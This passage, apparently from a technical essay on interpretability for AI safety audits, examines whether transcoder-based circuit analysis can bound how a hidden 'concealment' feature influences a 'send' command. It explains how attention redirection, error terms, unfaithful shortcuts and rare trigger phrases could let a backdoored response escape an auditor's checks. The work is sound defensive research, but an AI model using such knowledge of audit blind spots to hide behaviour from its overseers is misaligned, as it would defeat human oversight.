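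Removing C can also change the denominator, which rescales everything else that S reads. If C fires at 38.4 and the rest of the stream is a perpendicular vector of length 51.2, the whole stream has length √(38.4² + 51.2²) = 64 and the denominator is 1. Without C, the length is 51.2 and the denominator is 0.8. If the rest of the stream contributes 16 to S before division, S's pre-activation is 16 with C and 16/0.8 = 20 without it. This change of 4 exceeds the limit, even though C's virtual weight to S could be zero.

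Some evidence suggests that denominators matter in practice. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to a model and to its replacement, with the replacement's denominators frozen. The two often responded in similar directions but by very different amounts, and the researchers suspect that freezing the denominators caused the difference in size.

### Explaining attention through pairs of features

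To get below these limits, an auditor needs to know why heads read the tokens they do. The attention score is a product of two vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to explain attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The term for a feature *f* at the token that the head writes to and a feature *g* at the token that it reads is

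$$a_f\, a_g \times (d_f^T\, W_{QK}\, d_g)$$

where $a_f$ and $a_g$ are the activations. The last factor is fixed, like a virtual weight. The full score also includes terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' scores, the model stopped saying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. This suggests that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to a token. An auditor who finds and limits a few important heads may therefore miss others that take over.

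In the multiple-choice prompt, the relevant heads tend to attend to tokens where "correct answer" features are active, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. This fills in much of what the earlier graph omitted. But Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads responded to matching properties and another to mismatches. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. "Yellow" and "banana" together raise the score in the first set and lower it in the second, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite. Much the same banana features lead to "plausible properties" through one set and to "discordant statements" through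 the other, so the features alone don't determine the result. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the inputs to these heads' scores changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

The method is harder to use for claims about all inputs because its weights through MLP layers are not fixed, and may describe only the prompt under study. Many routes through attention heads can connect two transcoder features several layers apart, so Kamath and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer. Each connection then passes through at most one layer of heads, but also through the original MLP neurons, which is why the weights are no longer fixed. The researchers tried two alternatives that kept the fixed weights of transcoders, but so much error accumulated that error terms dominated the graphs.

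A token's score also doesn't fully determine its attention weight. A head may attend to token 10 because that token's score is high or because all the other scores are low. The method gives the scores for every token, but researchers have to search them by hand for the ones that matter.

Other work reduces the number of pairs to examine, which can exceed a billion for a single head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for a few directions that explain a head's scores, without training a dictionary, and finds readable ones that represent categories of meaning and which items in a text belong together. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that heads connect fewer tokens. Explaining 90% of the effect between features then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times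 fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. In the sparse model, unused pairs of tokens have exactly zero effect, but which pairs are unused depends on the text.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) comes closer to a description that doesn't depend on the text. It calculates the attention score between every pair of features from the weights, then applies the softmax over all the features in the dictionary. In a real prompt, however, the softmax is over tokens, which vary in number and content and each have many active features. A pair with a high attention weight relative to the whole dictionary can therefore have a low one on a particular text, or the reverse.

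### Replacing the heads

Another approach does for attention what transcoders do for MLP layers. It is needed because of attention superposition, where one behaviour is spread over several heads and one head takes part in several behaviours. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that move between tokens using a mixture of the original heads' patterns. Restricting each feature to a single head increased the number of active features needed for the same accuracy by a factor of two to four.

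These features show what moves and where, but they still use the original attention patterns. Some give a pattern a negative weight, for example to subtract the previous token's value from the current one's. Their combined weights can then be negative and may not add up to 1, so the averaging argument has to be applied to each original head separately.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. They struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active features. About 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. All of them were involved in induction, the kind of copying seen with "Aunt Sally". The researchers suspect that simple pairs may not describe attention faithfully, and moved on to more complex ones.

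*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) replaces the whole attention layer with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which has thousands of small heads. Each head reads one direction and writes one direction, and only the most active heads contribute at each token. The weights from C to a Lorsa head and from that head to S are therefore fixed, as they are between transcoder features.

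For Llama 3.1 8B, each replacement layer has about 32,000 heads instead of 32, with 128 active on each token, and eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer. Simplifying what the heads copy worked better than simplifying how they determine which tokens to attend to. Accuracy fell when the QK part had fewer dimensions, so the researchers kept its original size and had groups of heads share it.

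Language models could explain Lorsa heads about as well as autoencoder features, with 6 better results, 3 worse and 15 ties. Some heads can be interpreted only as a group. For example, on the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

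In the 2026 version of the paper, He and colleagues also report clean circuits that hold across inputs in a toy transformer in which they had made every layer sparse. In February 2026, their group, OpenMOSS, introduced "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders with Lorsa, in its *Llamascopium* release notes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the site lists the pairs of features that contributed most to where that node attended. Each graph still describes only one prompt.

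Lorsa doesn't by itself make the worst case smaller. With 128 active heads in each of two layers and a combined weight of 0.01 from C to S through each head, the copying total would be 256 × 0.64 ≈ 164. The total would be smaller if only a few Lorsa heads connected C to S, but removing C could also change which heads are among the most active.

### From pair weights to a bound

None of these methods yet gives a useful limit on redirected attention for every input, but the fixed QK weights do allow one to be written down. Suppose that removing C changes none of a head's scores by more than δ. The worst case is one in which the scores of some tokens rise by δ and those of all the others fall by δ. This multiplies the odds between the two groups by $e^{2\delta}$, and the largest share of attention that can move as a result is

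$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{1+e^{\delta}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

The change in S is at most this share times the range of values the head could copy, which was 80 in the invented network. If δ is small, this limit is much lower than 80.

δ is hard to keep small because it is a product of two activations. If C fires at 64 on a token that the head reads, it adds $64\; x_i^T W_{QK}\, d_C$ to the score, and $x_i$ also has length 64. Even if $W_{QK}\, d_C$ has a length of only 0.01, C can change the score by 64 × 64 × 0.01 ≈ 41, enough to move practically all of the head's attention. To limit redirection to 0.64, the same as copying, δ must be at most 0.016, so the length of $W_{QK}\, d_C$ must be at most about 0.000004. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the QK matrix depend on the distance between the two tokens, so this limit on length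 would have to hold at every distance.

A head whose QK part does not depend on C would meet the condition, but nothing in ordinary training specifically encourages this. On a text where many features fire weakly, the true effect on the score would be far smaller than the worst case. Proving that requires a limit on which features can fire together and how strongly, and the pair weights don't provide one. For very small attention-only transformers, researchers have used other methods to account for the softmax on every input, with proofs written for one specific task.

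## Bounding the difference between the replacement and the model

All the limits calculated so far describe the replacement model, because they use the transcoders' weights. Developers deploy the original model, which has its own MLP layers. The two models can give different outputs, or reach the same output by different steps. A claim that C (concealment) has little effect on S (the send command) requires both differences to be small on every input.

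### Error terms

When a vector *x* enters an MLP layer, the error term is the part of the layer's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce:

$$\varepsilon(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)$$

To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on it, record the error at every layer and token, and add these errors to the transcoders' outputs as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, so this "local replacement model" gives exactly the same outputs as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the match holds only for that prompt, because another prompt has different errors. In an attribution graph, error nodes connect to later features but have no connections from earlier ones, so an effect can't be traced back past them.

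The errors are substantial. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. When the 18-layer replacement ran without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on about 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

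Agreement between the replacement and the model depends heavily on the test prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and its replacement on prompts from a few memory tasks. That figure does not measure how often the two would agree on an attacker's prompts.

Part of the disagreement comes from errors that build up. Each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives the slightly wrong output of the transcoders before it.

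### How far the error could move S

*Circuit Tracing* doesn't define "normalised", but its training loss squares the errors, so 21.7% is probably the squared error divided by the squared size of the layer's output. If the output of an MLP layer in the invented network has length 20, the error has length

$$\sqrt{0.217} \times 20 \approx 9.3$$

S's encoder vector has length 1, so an error of this size could raise or lower S's pre-activation by up to 9.3, but the claim allows a change of only 3. Even if 21.7% were a ratio of lengths instead of squared lengths, the error would have length 4.3, which is still too much. To fit within the 1.72 left after the direct route, the squared error would have to be below about 0.7%.

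A limit that holds for every input has to allow for an error that points straight along S's encoder vector. An error in a random direction would typically move S by only 9.3/64 ≈ 0.15, but errors don't point in random directions.

Any information about concealment in the first layer's error stays in the stream when C is removed, so the measured effect of C can be smaller than the effect of concealment. Removing C can also change the second layer's error. If that error keeps its length of 9.3 but reverses direction when C is removed, S changes by up to 18.6. The feature graph has no path from C to S that accounts for this change.

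### From an average to a maximum

The 21.7% figure is an average over text like the training data, so it doesn't limit the error on any single token. The same is true of the average loss after pruning. For example, if every output has length 20, a squared error of 20% on each of 999 tokens and 1,720% on the thousandth also averages 21.7%, but the error on the thousandth token has length 83.

Even as an average, such a score can hide large errors. A common version is the fraction of variance unexplained:

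$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of *x* and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the data. Because this divides one average by another, a few very large values can determine the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders on the residual stream, where most of the variance often lies along a single direction. If that direction has a share *w* of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction in all the other directions is approximately

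$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{other}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounted for about 99.9% of the variance (*w*). The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The large values behind the dominant direction can be mostly the same across inputs, so the model's information about a particular text probably lies mainly in the other directions.

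Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In Qwen, this lowered the error in the other directions by about a third but left more than 20% of their variance unexplained. Transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs, whose variance may be less concentrated in one direction, but the same arithmetic applies.

An average over layers can also hide differences between them. *DifFRACT* (2026) fitted 32 transcoders to an image generator. The normalised squared error was between 0.001 and 0.011 for the transcoders that process text and between 0.04 and 0.30 for those that process the image.

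### Where the errors are large

Errors can be especially large on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled letters and random capitals, for an office macro that searches for passwords. The model refused. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal features got their input. They weren't surprised, because a transcoder has little chance to learn from text like this.

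In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this in a small model they had trained only on simple stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, an autoencoder on one of the middle layers used nearly 30% more features than on the clean text. Unusual inputs often had larger reconstruction errors too. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar measure flagged successful jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, as unusual. The average error is therefore least informative about the kind of text an attacker would write.

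The error can also grow on a few topics while staying the same everywhere else. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a language model but kept the unedited model's cross-layer transcoder. It then measured the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. The median score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, including paraphrases, but barely changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. Training the transcoder further on general wiki text didn't restore the score.

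A hidden response to an odd phrase could leave the average error unchanged in the same way.

### What a maximum would require

The largest possible error is well defined, because the weights of both the MLP layer and the transcoder are known and the normalised input always has length 64. But testing can't find it. In 4,096 dimensions, an auditor would need more than 10^1,200 test vectors to have one within a distance of 32 of every possible input, and would also need to know how fast the error can change between them. Real texts produce only a small part of these inputs, but nobody has described which part.

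A JumpReLU makes some error unavoidable. Suppose two almost identical inputs put the earlier feature M just below and just above its threshold of 5, so that its contribution to S jumps from 0 to 5.01. The original MLP layer has no jumps, so its outputs on the two inputs are almost the same. Unless another feature jumps in the opposite direction at the same point, the error on at least one of the inputs must change S's pre-activation by about 2.5, which is more than the 1.72 available.

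This also means that the worst case for M was partly an artefact of the replacement. The original model has no sudden rise of 5.01 there, so the error term would cancel the rise in the transcoder. But an auditor who bounds features and errors separately has to add the two bounds, which ignores this cancellation.

### What the errors contain

Some of the error comes from missing features, which a larger dictionary could add. To estimate how much, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to predict each error vector with a linear function of the activation the autoencoder was meant to reproduce. A random error would not be predictable at all, but they could predict about half of the error this way, with the share varying from 15% to 72% between autoencoders.

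Engels and colleagues call the remainder nonlinear error, and it may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, when the number of active features was fixed. If this trend continues, even a very large autoencoder would still have this error. They also trained new autoencoders on the errors. The one trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its input less accurately and had less interpretable features than the one trained on the predictable part.

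The nonlinear error still affects the model's performance. When the researchers inserted the reconstructions into the model, both kinds of error raised its loss roughly in proportion to their size. Larger and smaller autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same tokens, so training a larger one may not help on the texts where the auditor most needs better reconstructions.

Restricting the domain reduces the error but doesn't remove the nonlinear part. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained only on clinical text left smaller errors than general-purpose ones, but a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

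### The same outputs by different steps

A transcoder with no error on its training text could still misrepresent how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it might have learned a fundamentally different function, and that the difference would show only on other inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness is their term for the degree to which a replacement reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original model.

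Suppose that a neuron in the second MLP layer of the invented network adds the following amount to S's pre-activation:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c + h - 64)$$

Here *c* is the strength of concealment in the stream, which can't exceed 64, and *h* is the strength of a signal for the odd phrase. On any text without the phrase, *h* is 0 and the neuron adds nothing. A transcoder trained on such texts can leave the neuron out with zero error. If *h* is 64 on an attacker's text and *c* is 10, the neuron adds 10 to S, and removing concealment lowers S by 10. The feature graph would show only the harmless weight of 0.02.

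In this example, the replacement has too few steps because one of them never showed up in the data. A cross-layer transcoder can also skip a step that the model uses all the time. In the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" example from Ameisen and colleagues, the separate transcoders also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthen one another. The cross-layer graph lacks this loop.

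The researchers don't know whether the original model has the loop. If it does, suppressing "Denmark" halfway through the original would weaken the later Copenhagen signal. The same change would not affect that signal in the cross-layer version, because the early Copenhagen features have already determined what they will write to the later layers.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. In *Circuit Tracing*, the penalty for a feature depends on its activation times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined decoder length of √4 = 2. Four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total of 4. (*Circuit Tracing* applies a tanh function to each feature's product, which flattens the penalty for large values.) The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature writes the result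 of a later calculation directly than when a later feature fires and carries it out.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested this on a small network that computes a logical function in known steps. The cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step circuits that gave the same behaviour. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models that cross-layer and separate transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

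Shortcuts are a problem for safety claims because they look like fixed connections. In the original model, other features may block or strengthen the intermediate step, so the effect of C on S varies with the text. But the same effect can appear in the replacement as part of a virtual weight that never changes.

### A transcoder that memorises its data

Separate transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example in which the right answer is known. The original "model" is a single layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input, which two ReLU neurons per number can do exactly:

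$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, most numbers are zero and the others are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right features, one for positive values of each number and one for negative values.

Olah then replaced some of the data with copies of one fixed input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The original layer is the same as before and does nothing special with *p*. But when 5% of the data consisted of copies of *p*, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises *p* and writes *p*:

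$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The features that should have handled the first three numbers had shifted so that they no longer fired on *p*. With the extra feature, the transcoder needs one active feature for *p* instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah found that this kind of memorising depends on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, so it requires both.

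Suppose λ = 1, *b* = 2, and no other feature fires. On *p*, the feature fires at 3 − 2 = 1 and writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the second number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer gives (1, 0.9, 1), but the feature fires at 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 and writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder's first output therefore depends on the second input, a connection that doesn't exist in the original layer.

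Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and standard disclaimers. A language model may well memorise these, and if it does, a transcoder should have features for them. But the toy model shows that such a feature isn't enough to conclude that the language model memorised anything.

### Testing by perturbation

Researchers test whether two models take the same steps by changing something partway through both and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs for 20 prompts and removed each feature in turn from the original model by subtracting its contribution from the MLP outputs over a short range of layers. They then compared the relative change in each later feature with the influence the graph predicted. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 means that they are unrelated.

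This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the important connections, but weak evidence for a limit such as 3, because a Spearman correlation compares only rankings. If every real effect were ten times as large as predicted, the correlation would still be 1. The comparison also left out whether each effect was positive or negative.

Direct effects were also almost certain to pass the test, because removing C's decoder vector from the stream changes S's input by exactly the amount the virtual weight gives, as long as attention and normalisation stay frozen. The informative part of the test is therefore how well the graph predicts indirect effects, which act through other features.

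The researchers also measured the mismatch in the experiment mentioned earlier, where they made the same change in the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared difference of about 0.4. These figures are consistent if the responses were about equally large, since two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

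That difference is already too large for the claim about S. If the replacement predicts that removing C changes the stream by a vector of length 10, the true change could differ from the prediction by a vector of length √0.4 × 10 ≈ 6.3. In the worst case, S would read all of that difference.

The discrepancies compounded over later layers, slowly in direction but drastically in size. Separate transcoders were about as faithful in direction as the cross-layer ones. Larger dictionaries had smaller reconstruction errors but were slightly less faithful in direction and clearly less faithful in size, so a developer can't assume that reducing reconstruction error makes the steps more faithful.

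The tests in the case studies were less strict. The researchers usually changed groups of features together, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. To change the model's output, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation instead of switching them off. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

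### When a removal test misleads

A large effect doesn't always mean the model uses the feature. Delisle and Tan ranked autoencoder features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In five models, fewer than 7 of the top 50 features had a match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, whereas between 23 and 31 of 50 randomly picked features would have had a match.

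Many of the unmatched features help to reproduce the dominant direction in the stream. Several do this together, and each also writes in other directions, where the others cancel it. Removing one feature leaves the others' output in those directions partly uncancelled. Removing only the part outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the average damage in the four models tested. Much of the apparent importance of these features therefore came from how the autoencoder had split the reconstruction among them, which varied from one training run to the next.

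Like other tests, all of these experiments also cover only particular prompts and changes. If 20 randomly chosen prompts all passed a faithfulness test, then by the rule from repeated testing, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of similar prompts would fail.

The neuron that responds to the odd phrase would pass the test on every prompt without the phrase, because it stays off whether or not C is removed. Ameisen and colleagues also tried adding random directions to the stream, which covers a wider range of internal states. But a random vector of length 64 in 4,096 dimensions typically adds only about 1 to the phrase's signal, and the neuron might need 50 or more to fire.

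### Training for faithfulness

Instead of testing for faithfulness afterwards, developers can try to train for it. Olah suggests matching the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each number in a layer's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. For a ReLU transcoder, the Jacobian at an input *x* is a sum over the features that are active there:

$$J_{TC}(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{T}$$

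The same decoder vectors $d_i$ and encoder vectors $e_i$ determine the virtual weights, so a transcoder with the wrong Jacobian is likely to have misleading virtual weights too.

In the toy model, each output depends only on the input in the same position. The original Jacobian at *p* therefore has ones on the diagonal for the first three numbers and zeros elsewhere in that block. The memorised feature (with λ = 1) fills the whole three-by-three block with ones. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating both matrices in full would be very expensive for a real model, so the method multiplies them by random vectors *v* and compares the results:

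$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \| J_{MLP}\,v - J_{TC}\,v \|_2^2$$

The penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off.

Olah doesn't regard this as a finished solution. A transcoder might lower the penalty without matching the model's computation any better, by using features with large weights and very negative biases that barely fire but still change the Jacobian. A perfect match might also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons, those neurons also respond a little to other things, and a readable description should leave those responses out. The penalty, like the reconstruction loss, applies only at the training inputs. At an input without the odd phrase, the hidden neuron is off and its slope is zero, so matching the Jacobian there wouldn't reveal it.

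*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how close ordinary transcoders come to the original Jacobian. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was only about 0.3. For comparison, the two three-by-three blocks in the toy example have a similarity of 0.58, even though one of them is plainly wrong. (The settings are very different, and since some mismatch is expected from superposition, 0.3 doesn't mean that most of the transcoder is false.)

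Nearly all of that similarity came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match a single neuron in the original layer. On their own, these features also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. The other features also tended to differ between training runs. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in a second run. That is close to 20,480, the count if each of the layer's neurons is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activations.

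Features that don't match a neuron can still have clear meanings. When the researchers searched for features that fire on particular two-word phrases, they found a transcoder feature for about three quarters of the phrases but almost no matching neurons. So C might have an accurate label and fire reliably on concealment, yet have a virtual weight of 0.02 to S that reflects the random numbers training started from. A second training run with a different start would be an easy way to check whether C and its weight reappear.

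The same evidence makes cross-layer transcoders look worse. In preliminary results from two public ones, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features that wrote more to later layers were less similar to any neuron in their own layer.

They also tried starting the transcoder's encoder vectors at the directions that neurons read from instead of randomly. After training, 92% of encoder vectors in one layer were still fairly similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after a random start, and training reached the same loss sooner. This ties the features more closely to parts of the original model. But the study measured faithfulness only with Jacobians, not interventions, so it doesn't show that the replacement would respond correctly if C were removed.

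Another approach trains the transcoders on how they behave inside the whole model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds transcoders to a base model's MLP layers and trains them to imitate a reasoning model. Besides the usual reconstruction error, training uses a "bridging loss", which feeds activations from partway through one model into the remaining layers of the other and penalises any difference in the final predictions. This discourages errors that look small at one layer but disrupt later ones. However, training can't practically cover all 2^*L* ways to combine original and replacement layers in a model with *L* layers (65,536 for 16 layers), and it still relies on a sample of text.

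An auditor can avoid the error term by keeping the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that a small fraction of the neurons, the most active on each token, predicted the original model's output better than transcoders did when combined with a trained linear correction for each layer. Their reconstruction error was larger, which suggests that some of what transcoders reproduce has little effect on the model's behaviour. With every neuron included and no correction, the error is zero on every input, and the auditor is studying the model's own computation. But the auditor must then interpret neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, and the connections between them no longer have names such as "concealment" and "send".

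## Choosing models and decompositions with fewer connections

The bounds on the effect of C (concealment) grew large mainly because C has so many small connections, and going back to the original neurons doesn't reduce their number. A developer could instead train a model with few connections, or an auditor could look for a description of an existing model that needs few connections.

### Training a model with mostly zero weights

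Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix. The share they kept usually fell over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

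To find the part of a model that performs a task, the researchers removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss on that task low. They fixed each removed unit at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer fires on any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

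Another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. An attention head tells nested lists from flat ones by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so the signal should fade as a list gets longer. When the researchers gave the complete model very long nested lists, it closed them with one bracket instead of two. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Safety auditors would want this kind of result, because the researchers used the weights to find inputs that the task's examples hadn't covered.

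The 2026 paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* finds that many non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

For the claim about C and S (the send command), sparse weights help support the premise that small connections are harmless. A weight of exactly zero passes nothing on, however strongly C fires. If the developer deploys the sparse model itself, there is no transcoder, so there is no error term. But one unit can still affect another when the weight between them is zero. At many points in these models, only the quarter of units with the largest activations keep their values, so a strong unit can switch off another. Units can also affect one another through normalisation and the softmax in attention.

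The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls weight sparsity a very straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, but at "a terrible cost".

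Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model and an ordinary model together, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow subject such as deception, to support the case that a system is safe. But the sparse model would be a replacement for the ordinary one, so an auditor would again have to bound its error and test whether it takes the same steps as the ordinary model.

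### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on simple English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks. The circuits looked readable, but some were inaccurate descriptions of the model they came from.

One test used a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" if the sentence began with a man's name and "when" if it began with a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 units. Pruning can therefore create a behaviour by removing some parts of a model and keeping others.

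A pruned circuit for the sensible task left out an important step in how the original model finds the name. In the original model, an attention head attends back to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the units the head copies from fire strongly only on names.

The circuits could also fail on new inputs. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should refer to Leo, the first person named. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The original model was right 81% of the time on sentences about two people of the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 found a circuit that did well on different-gender sentences, but many of these circuits were almost always wrong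 on same-gender ones.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. The replication also set removed units to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. An auditor can avoid the problem by keeping every connection, but this takes more work. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. For the bracket-counting circuit, the total is about 1,500.

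### Transcoders with exact zeros

If the model already exists, an auditor can still train a transcoder with fewer connections. A sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder multiplies each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a mask $M_{ij}$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\tilde{V}_{ij} = M_{ij}\,V_{ij}$$

Training optimises the mask together with the features and penalises the connections the mask keeps. Two features are therefore connected on every input or on none. To keep the features close to the original model, each training step also runs the transcoder in the ordinary way, on the original model's activations. The sparse version still takes its attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model, so it doesn't explain either.

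Exact zeros can make a large difference to the bounds. In the earlier example with C in the first of 16 layers and S in the last, C's effect on S could reach about 50. That assumed weights of 0.02 and about 15 active features in each layer between. Suppose instead that every feature reads from at most three features in each earlier layer. The same formula then gives

$$64 \times 0.02 \times (1 + 3 \times 0.02)^{14} \approx 2.9$$

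which is just within the claim's limit of 3. This bound also holds however many features are active, whereas the 15 was only an average. It still assumes plain ReLUs and fixed denominators, and it leaves out attention. It also needs the remaining weights to be small, but a transcoder with fewer connections may need stronger ones. A direct weight of 0.05 from C to S would exceed the limit on its own, because 64 × 0.05 = 3.2.

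The auditor could also trace every connection back from S and check whether any path leads to C. If none does, C has no effect on S through these connections, whatever their weights. But if each feature has 100 connections, three steps back can reach a million features, about twice as many as the public Llama 3.2 1B transcoder contains.

On Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, a sparsely connected transcoder became more accurate as it kept more connections. With about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, but many other features never fired, and errors built up from layer to layer. Feature splitting also added connections, because a feature that could have read from a single "animal" feature needed separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" features.

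Even a perfect mask would put zeros only in the replacement, leaving the original model's weights unchanged. If the mask removes the weight of 0.02 from C to S, the original can still carry up to 1.28 along that route, and the difference becomes part of the error. A zero can also come from the kind of shortcut described in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. Suppose the original model first detects concealment and then uses it to drive S. The transcoder might drive S directly from a feature for the words "don't mention this", leaving C with no connection to S even though concealment affects S in the original.

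### Layers that multiply

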